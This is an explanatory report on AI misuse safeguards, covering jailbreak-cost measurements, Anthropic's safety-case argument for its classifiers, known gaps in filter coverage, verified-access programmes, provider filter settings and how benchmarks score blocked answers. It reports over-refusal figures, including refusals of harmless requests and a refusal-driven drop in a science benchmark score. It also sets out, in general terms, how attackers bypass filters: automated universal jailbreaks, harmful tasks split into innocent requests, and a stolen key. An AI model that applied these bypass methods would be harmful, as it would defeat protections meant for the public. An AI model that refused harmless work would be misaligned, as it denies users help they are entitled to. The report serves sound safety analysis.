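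*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures a model's robustness by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks, several hundred thousand prompts in all, against four models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, it estimated a cost of $58 to find a jailbreak that worked in every area tested, and $24 for hacking alone. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

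The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. With expert help, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. A different set of attacks could also change the dollar amounts, but the gap of more than a hundredfold is too wide to be an artifact of the method.

These measurements also go out of date as attackers automate. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October, Anthropic compared its own automated system with entrants in its bounty programme for breaking the biology classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic can use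 the system to find and fix weaknesses before release, but an attacker with similar tools would save as much time.

Developers are also making the models themselves more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists them significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of new training methods. That improvement is in the model's weights, so it adds to any protection the filters provide.

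### The argument that safeguards keep the risk acceptable

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI published an example safety case for misuse safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic made an early version of its own argument about biological weapons the same month and expanded it in the February 2026 risk report.

A developer needs such an argument once it can no longer rely on its model being too weak to help. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, although every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and relies on safeguards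 to block that help.

Anthropic argues that because making a biological weapon takes months, a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. A jailbreak that works only briefly, or that makes the model's answers worse, would therefore be of little use. The main danger is a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact, and the classifiers make these hard to find. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new one and hires companies to search the dark web for others, so that it can change the classifiers in response. It also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers and protects the model weights against theft. From this, Anthropic concluded in February that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible".

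The argument depends heavily on people needing sustained help, and Anthropic says it cannot be confident that they do. Somebody might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. Anthropic's trial gives some reason for concern, because participants' scores rose two and a half times with only two days of access. But their plans also contained critical failures, which supports Anthropic's view, since correcting them would presumably take more questions. If brief help is enough, the classifiers still block many requests, but occasional misses matter much more.

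Another premise is that Anthropic will hear about universal jailbreaks. More than 100 people a month have taken part in its bounty programme, but the automated system's success in October suggests that they had missed better attacks. In 2025 Anthropic also planned to search past traffic for jailbreaks with slower, more accurate classifiers. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not actionable enough. It therefore depends more on people reporting or advertising jailbreaks, which a capable attacker has no reason to do.

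The argument also depends on the classifiers running, and they did not run on some traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that its biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no flags were recorded for review. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out a would-be attacker.

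Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is reasonably reassuring, but the search was itself a kind of filter, and staff would not have seen any misuse it missed. There were also about 2,700 exchanges per person on average, so short conversations could have added up to sustained help.

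The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February assessment, which did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as low, "but still not negligible". Anthropic gives no numbers for "very low" or "low", so outsiders cannot work out how much its risk estimate rose.

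A public case in hacking tested the premise about rapid repair. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a jailbreak. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic had addressed the problem, and the model returned the next day. The repair worked, but for almost three weeks the model's withdrawal was the safeguard that protected the public. An unreported attack would have remained usable during that time.

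Records of real misuse are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Anthropic (2026) describes malicious operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. These operations used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Strong safeguards may have driven attackers to the other models. But Fable 5 was publicly available for at most about nine weeks of that period, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic detected.

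### What filters cannot reach

A filter protects a model only while requests have to pass through it. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the original filters. According to UK AISI, basic techniques also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precisely it works.

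Stolen weights create the same problem. Anthropic says its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. The risk profile for those groups should include the unfiltered model. Attackers can also bypass filters without the weights. According to The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off this access within a day of learning about it.

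Filters also have trouble catching harmful tasks that are split into innocent-looking requests. In 10 of the 11 breaks reported by Trajectory Labs, testers had split a task into requests that were each defensive or educational. The requests never included the target or the overall aim, and when the testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Six of the 10 sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, but it did not test them alone. If they could have, Fable 5.1 added little danger in these cases.

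Finally, a filter cannot catch an error that its policy does not cover. Anthropic states that its argument assumes attackers want the kinds of help its rules were written to refuse. Ordinary businesses face this problem more often. For example, every filter on the pharmacy chatbot may work perfectly and still let through a wrong answer about Anna's tablets.

### Limits in principle, and the value of raising costs

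Some of these limits would remain no matter how good the classifiers became. A filter that judges each request alone and blocks nothing the policy permits will not stop someone who can assemble a harmful result from permitted answers. To stop them, the developer has to block some permitted requests, which increases false positives, or examine many requests together. The second approach fails if the person spreads the requests over several accounts or providers, because no single provider sees the whole plan.

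No filter can perfectly sort all possible code into harmful and harmless by what the code does. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will ever behave in a given way. A filter could still stop all harmful code by blocking everything it cannot show to be safe, but it would inevitably block some harmless programs too.

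A filter may also be less capable than the model it protects. If it cannot distinguish two messages, it has to treat them alike, even when the main model can identify one as a harmful request. UK AISI warns that more capable models may be easier to attack for this reason, if they can interpret a language that a weaker monitoring model cannot. A larger filter narrows the gap but uses more compute. Activation probes, which read the main model's internal state, are a partial solution that needs less compute.

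These arguments rule out perfect filters, but defenders of filtering reply that filters only need to make misuse harder. UK AISI, which makes a version of this case, expects that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, because models with a given ability quickly become cheaper to build and not every developer will protect its models. But strong defences on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare.

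The buffer before open-weight models match closed ones appears to be shrinking for hacking. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even a few months are useful if software companies use them to find and repair flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. They help less in biology because robust defences against biological weapons are much harder to build than defences against hacking, as Anthropic points out.

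Raising the cost of an attack also helps only when the attacker has no cheaper alternative. A filter that costs $14,000 to defeat does not protect the public from someone who can get the same help from another model for $58, though it does guard against misuse of abilities that other models lack. FAR.AI concludes that overall security depends on the weakest leading model an attacker can reach. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the harm done with its own model while reducing the total risk to the public much less.

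For attackers who do need the stronger model, the filter's effect depends on their resources. Having to spend $14,000, or a day of an expert's time, would stop some small criminal groups and most people acting on impulse, but would hardly matter to a state. The risk profile should include both states and these less-resourced attackers, since the same filter may nearly eliminate the risk from the latter without changing the risk from states.

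Making attacks harder does not prevent accidents. Anna is not trying to get past the filters, so she could still get a wrong answer about her tablets. The chain would reduce that risk more by having pharmacists check a sample of the chatbot's answers and by writing a filter for the mistakes they find.

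## How does configuration change the risk of the same model?

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but a stranger who asks for a working exploit will not get one from Fable, while a penetration tester whom Anthropic has vetted can get one from Mythos. The filters change the chance that an attempt gets help, and the vetting changes who can make an attempt, so an estimate of expected harm has to specify both.

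Fable and Mythos hardly differ for most work. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The gap appears in tests that trigger the filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Anthropic reports a score of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with an Opus model completing the tasks that Fable's filters blocked. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a much smaller gap on a test of scientific research, 75.3% against 74.6%.

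The name "Mythos" covers several configurations. In June, security partners received Mythos 5 without the hacking filters, while Anthropic planned to give biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters still on. In the Fable 5.1 system card, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with its safeguards off in the hacking tests, but the model on the API without a system prompt in the tests of harmful requests. A risk estimate for "Mythos" that is right for a security team's configuration could therefore be wrong for a virology laboratory's.

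### Access for verified users

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme for security professionals had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants in that period could ask to have blocks lifted for work that also has defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to show that it is real. The programme did not lift blocks on work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

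Since 6 October there have been three tiers, and they include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each one allows:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
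| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Up to 25 |

Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic's published system prompt for Fable 5.1 therefore simplifies when it describes Mythos 5.1 as available to approved organisations "without those measures".

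Vetting works by changing the mix of people who ask. Suppose 1 in 50 members of the public who want a working exploit intends to attack somebody, compared with 1 in 5,000 vetted professionals. If the assistant answers 10,000 such requests without a filter, it helps attackers 200 times when the requests come from the public and twice when they come from vetted professionals. A filter that checks only the text could not achieve this reduction, because an attacker and a professional may send the same words.

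The advantage disappears if an attacker takes over a vetted account, so the programme also sets security rules. Applicants for Red Team Access must attest that they use devices the organisation controls, login methods that resist phishing, and background checks. Under Defense Access, API keys in Anthropic's developer console must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will not allow API keys there. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview used it for about two weeks. A seven-day limit would have ended their access sooner, unless they could also obtain the replacement key.

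Approval often has no effect on its own. On the API, an administrator must also assign the tier to a specific workspace (a separate area within the company's account) other than the default one. If the company exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses this access until the company is back within the limit. A firm approved for all three tiers could run four configurations of Claude Opus 5.5 at once, one for each tier and one for everyone else, so if an employee reports that "Claude refused", the security team needs to know which workspace the request came from.

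Security firms also need separate approval before they use the access for customers. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff operate the model and review what the customer receives. It also accepts defensive products in which customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, presumably because it would have vetted the firm but not those customers.

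The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology filters for professional research and keeps the other filters. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI has similar arrangements. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. An independent biologist could not qualify, but an independent security researcher can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access.

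A separate product name does not show whether a company has changed the filters or the model. Anthropic's comparison for Mythos 5.2 lists both GPT-6 Astra and a "GPT-6 Cyber" from OpenAI. GPT-6 Cyber might be Astra with looser filters, or it might have different weights. If the weights differ, results for one are poor evidence about the other.

These programmes also give the developers influence over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent and data as a source of advantage in security. A hospital whose application is rejected has to defend itself with a weaker model, and attackers who have found another way to get a strong one may attack before it can reapply. The developer's estimate of misuse leaves out this harm, although it results from the same setting.

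### The system prompt

The best measurements of a system prompt's effect come from the Fable 5.1 system card. Anthropic sent each model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas, and harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects. It ran the tests on the API without a system prompt, and on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, with that product's system prompt. The production classifiers were off both times.

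Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests without the prompt and to 99.53% with it. It refused none of the harmless requests without the prompt and 0.34% with it. Expressed as failures per 1,000 requests, the results for four models are:

| Model | Harmful requests assisted, API | Harmful requests assisted, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
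|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 53.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Fable 5 | 30.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Opus 5 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.4 |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 does worst of the four models on harmful requests. On claude.ai, it nearly ties Fable 5 for the best result. The claude.ai system prompt removes 91% of Fable 5.1's failures but only 60% of Opus 5's. A buyer who chose Fable 5.1 over Opus 5 based on the claude.ai figures, then used the API without a system prompt, would have the model that does worse on harmful requests in that setting.

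Most of the 53 failures per 1,000 were less serious than the figure suggests. Anthropic grades strictly, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one example, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and a harm reduction charity might consider some of them good advice.

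The prompt also matters in longer conversations. In Anthropic's child safety tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of conversations on the API and in 100% on claude.ai. The margin of error on the 84% is 6 points, so the difference is too large to be chance. Without the prompt, the model sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and then gave specific details about grooming tactics.

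Whether the extra refusals are justified depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful, then at the measured rates the claude.ai prompt prevents about 49 harmful answers and causes about 337 mistaken refusals, or about 7 for each harmful answer prevented. This ratio is far lower than the 526 mistaken blocks per harmful request in the earlier single-filter example, largely because harmful requests are a thousand times as common here.

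Anthropic encourages API developers to add their own safety instructions, but the pharmacy chain's system prompt mostly covers opening hours and when to call a pharmacist. Nobody has measured how that prompt affects the chatbot's responses to requests about drugs or self-harm, so neither column of the table applies to it. The chain could borrow wording from the prompt Anthropic publishes, but it would then have to check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions about codeine.

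### Surfaces and hosts

In the hacking tests at launch, Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to refuse requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and the filters blocked every task. Anthropic's apps pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8 by default, but its API does not, so a plainly worded hacking request gets more help in the app. This probably adds little risk, because an API customer can send the same request to Opus 4.8 directly.

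A narrow interface can make a powerful model safer without vetting individual users. Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review. It runs on Mythos and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that partners' defence tools would get Mythos 5 in the same way. These customers benefit from the model's ability to find flaws but have no chat window in which to ask it for an exploit.

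Different hosts can also run different versions of a filter on the same model. Anthropic released its August update to the biology classifier first in its own apps and developer platform, and said Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow. In the meantime, a nurse who asked about a laboratory result might have received an answer from Fable on claude.ai, while the old classifier blocked the same question in a hospital app that used Fable through Bedrock.

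Another company's software can add a further setting. After Anthropic approves a group of users of the coding tool Cursor, somebody still has to turn on the relaxed hacking filters for each model, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*. Cursor checks the group's approval every two hours, so its dashboard may be briefly out of date. A record that lists only the model and Anthropic's decision would not show whether anybody had turned on the relaxed filters.

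Contracts can remove a layer of protection that users never see. Anthropic requires most customers of Fable and Mythos to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. Some eligible customers can use the models with no retention until a replacement system is ready. Classifiers still check each of their requests as it arrives, but Anthropic has much less to examine afterwards. The replacement system will store the data in the customer's own cloud, run automated checks there and, by default, leave any human review to the customer.

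Restricting an AI tool in one place can do little to reduce harm if people can still use it elsewhere without the restriction. In January 2026, after people had used the image tool in Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, the social network X limited image generation through Grok's account there to paying subscribers. Grok's separate app and website still let people edit pictures without paying. X then blocked everyone, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, but journalists could still get such pictures from the separate app. Anyone refused on X could use the app instead, so a test of X alone would have greatly overstated how much the restriction reduced the harm.

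### Settings that customers control

On IBM's watsonx, a platform for running models, customers decide much of the configuration. IBM turns on its filter for hate, abuse and profanity by default, but customers can set separate thresholds for inputs and outputs, or turn the filter off without needing approval. The filter for personal data has a fixed threshold of 0.8, so customers can only turn it on or off.

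IBM also offers a more powerful filter, Granite Guardian, which covers violence, jailbreaks and other risks. It is off by default, so a customer who accepts the standard settings gets a filter for abusive language and little else. Granite Guardian also checks only what the user sends. Its list of risks includes answers that are irrelevant or unsupported by the documents supplied, so a customer who turns it on could wrongly assume that it checks the model's output.

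The big cloud services use other scales and defaults. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and Google describe their services as of late 2025:

| Service | What the customer sets | Default | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | The severity at which to block, for each category | Blocks medium and high severity | Approved customers, for models Microsoft sells directly |
| Amazon Bedrock | A filter strength, for each category | No guardrail until the customer creates one and attaches it | The customer |
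| Google's Gemini API | The probability of harm at which to block, for each category | Off for newer models | The customer, except for protections such as those for child safety |
| IBM watsonx | A threshold between 0 and 1 | On for abusive language | The customer |

"High" has opposite meanings on Bedrock and Azure. On Bedrock, "high" strength is the strictest setting, while on Azure, a "high" severity threshold is the loosest ordinary setting because it lets low- and medium-severity content through. If the pharmacy chain moved its chatbot from Bedrock to Azure and kept the setting at "high", it would weaken its filters without realizing it.

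Google's filter estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, whereas Azure's rates how severe the harm would be. An obvious but mild insult can therefore score higher on Google's scale than an ambiguous question about poison, and no setting on one service exactly reproduces a setting on the other.

Defaults matter because small businesses rarely change them. A developer who connects a chatbot to a new Gemini model and never opens the safety settings relies on the model's training and the few protections that Google keeps switched on. On Azure, the same developer would have a filter set to medium severity from the first request. Neither default is obviously wrong, since a filter that is off by default blocks nothing by mistake and many developers add their own. Because defaults differ, readers learn very little from a statement that an assistant "uses the provider's default filters" unless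 it names the provider and the date.

### Language, region and age

IBM states that its filters can detect harmful content only in English text. Suppose the pharmacy chain ran its chatbot on watsonx and added a button for Spanish. The settings page would still show the guardrails as on, with the sliders unchanged, but the chain could no longer rely on them for Spanish conversations. Only the main model's training and any other filter the chain had bought would protect those customers. A model can also be less reliable in Spanish, so adding the button could weaken both the filters and the model's own protection.

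Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 do not help with this, because Spanish is not among the seven languages they combine.

A user's region can determine which outputs are available, as well as which products. When X changed Grok in January 2026, it also blocked pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis in the countries where such pictures are illegal. Testers in countries with and without such a law could have sent the same request on the same day and got different results. Location is an imperfect check because people can disguise where they are connecting from.

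Claude.ai is only for adults, but businesses that build on the API may serve minors if they follow additional rules in Anthropic's Usage Policy. A homework app for 14-year-olds could therefore run on Fable 5.1 through the API, where Anthropic supplies no system prompt. In the long child safety conversations, Anthropic measured 84% there, compared with 100% on claude.ai. The app's developer has to supply the instructions and filters that claude.ai already includes. Some answers would also harm a child more than an adult, so the risk would be higher even at the same failure rate.

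### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

A configuration also changes over time, often while the product's name stays the same. These are the main changes to Fable and to the access programme around it:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and a hidden safeguard against frontier AI development |
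| 10–11 June | Anthropic makes the hidden safeguard visible |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new hacking classifier |
| 6–7 August | A new biology classifier cuts biology-related fallbacks by about 85% |
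| 1 September | Fable 5.1 replaces the weights and may search source code for vulnerabilities |
| 6 October | The programme for security professionals gains three tiers and adds Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 replaces the weights again |

Between 9 June and the end of August, the name "Claude Fable 5" was used for systems with at least four different sets of safeguards. A test result from the first week after the June launch could differ considerably from one in mid-August, even if the model had not changed.

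The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

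Anthropic disputes that this made Fable dangerous. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the technique got past the filter but added almost nothing to expected harm, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models. But the tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report, and the government could reasonably have worried that the technique would also work on harder ones.

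Anthropic reports changing one safeguard for the model's return. It replaced the hacking classifier with a version trained to block Amazon's technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both sets extraordinarily strong. Its judgement of the earlier set is striking because the government had just kept the model from the public for almost three weeks.

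Anthropic presented the repair as a quick response to a minor bypass, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

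To avoid another such dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still take and how easily others could find the technique. The bypass in Amazon's report would presumably have scored low on added capability.

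Two months after the return, Anthropic let any user search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. Most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities.

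## What goes wrong when a test does not record the filters?

Readers can mistake a change in the filters for a change in the model. Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with a new hacking classifier, and Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, ran its benchmarks again. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% in software engineering, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging with data from running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a separate test of professional services work, the score went from 43.6% in June to 43.3%.

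Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which flags more harmless debugging requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. But it also writes that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which suggests that Fable itself became worse at debugging. If Opus did much of the work, Fable's own ability may not have changed. A count of the tasks that Opus took over would help show whether it did.

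### How testers scored Fable 5 in June 2026

Testers had faced the same problem at launch. A flagged request got either an answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer, so each tester had to decide which model's answers to count.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models on an index of ten benchmarks, tested Fable with fallback on and counted Opus's fallback answers as Fable's. The blended score was 64.9, nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model. Fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks, most of them scientific questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 2% on Artificial Analysis's test of office work. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench, the coding test, 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic's average for ordinary use, under 5% of sessions, therefore does not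 reliably predict the rate on a particular test.

Blending has little effect on the overall score when fallback is rare. If Opus scores 10 points lower than Fable on the flagged tasks, an 8% fallback rate lowers the overall score by 0.8 points.

Vals AI, another testing firm, also turned on fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and hacking, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). It then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this cut Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. GPQA Diamond must have had almost no weight in that index, because if it had made up even a tenth, its 37.6-point fall would have lowered the total by nearly 4 points. A chemistry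 department that looked only at the index would not have known that, without fallback, Fable left more than a third of the science questions unanswered.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, ran Fable in Claude Code, which switches models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards activated on about 35% of tasks. The testers therefore separated the tasks that Fable did alone from those where Opus did some or all of the work. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group and 17.6% for the second. The main results of Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, list the combined rate, 22.0%, next to Fable's name.

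OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on Fable's untouched tasks and 24.0% overall, which suggests that the mixed tasks were not much harder and that the switch itself lowered the pass rate. However, the published percentages are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had been mixed, the combined rate would have been 21.0%, whereas a combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% were mixed. The testers may have counted refusals and mixed tasks differently.

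The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests at all because of the 30-day retention rule. The rule applies on every platform, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, so ARC Prize would have had to leave its private questions on systems it did not control. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions, because a private test is valuable only as long as everyone can be confident that developers have not seen it. It did test a later Anthropic model, which scored 90.4% on the semi-private questions of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The retention rule applies to Mythos-class models and any similarly capable ones that Anthropic designates.

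### Why the switch was easy to miss

Claude Code recorded each switch as a separate event in its log but did not mark it in the answer text, so a tester who saved only the answers could not tell which ones Opus had written.

On the API, a refusal arrives as a successful response with no answer in it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide for users of its testing tool Inspect, warns that such a response typically scores zero, like a genuine failure. Inspect can now record which model produced each answer, or report an error when a classifier blocks one. But its fallback setting works only on Anthropic's API. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Inspect ignores it and shows a warning. The same test script can therefore collect answers from Opus on one host and zeros on another.

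Streaming can also affect the result. According to Anthropic, when an answer is not streamed, a fallback model that takes over partway through starts the answer again instead of continuing it.

When Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable for *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, they had read that flagged questions went to Opus 4.8. That happens in Anthropic's apps, but the fallback is optional in its API, where all 1,945 refused responses listed Fable as the model. They could establish this only because they had saved each response's model name and stop reason.

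In Claude Code, checking for refusals is not enough to tell whether filters affected a test. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) tested Fable there on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws, and found no refusals, error messages or cybersecurity flags. This is good evidence that the filters did not obstruct the work, but a count of model switches from the log would have strengthened it.

### Three things a score can describe

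A score can describe the bare model, the product as users get it, or the product with every block counted as a failure. These scores can differ widely. Okonkwo and colleagues report results for Fable on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable answered 1,051 questions and got 1,015 right, and the other 222 got no answer. Its score is 96.6% if only the answered questions count and 79.7% if the unanswered ones count as wrong.

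The score is 79.7% (1,015 ÷ 1,273) if the 222 blocked questions count as failures, and 96.6% (1,015 ÷ 1,051) if they are left out. If the blocked questions had fallen back to Opus 4.8, the score would have been between 94% and 97%, because Opus 4.8 got at least 179 of them right when the researchers tested it separately.

Similar calculations fill in the gaps in other published results. The figures marked "calculated" follow from the scores and counts that the testers published:

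| Test and model | Fable's own answers only | With fallback answers | Blocks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 89–100% (calculated) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| MedQA, Fable 5 | 96.6% | 94–97% (calculated) | 79.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 86% (calculated) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 42% (calculated) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Opus models helped Fable 5.1 with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench, an engineering benchmark. Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, and 32 of the 195 tasks that Opus helped with were solved. The low combined score could mean that Opus is worse at this work or that the flagged tasks were harder.

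The bare model's score is an estimate of what people could do with the model if the filters failed or somebody stole the weights. Users of Anthropic's apps can use the score with fallback answers to see what quality to expect. A developer who uses the API without fallback can use the score with blocks counted as failures to see how often the product will do the job.

Outside testers usually cannot turn the filters off, so they approximate the bare model by leaving out the blocked questions. But the blocked questions are not a random sample. Of the MedQA questions that Fable refused, 92.3% came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. On RareBench, a test of rare disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave only six usable answers, too few to measure its performance. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable matched or beat the other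 models on every benchmark once they excluded refusals. But they compared Fable's score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on nearly all the questions. A fair comparison would use the same questions for every model.

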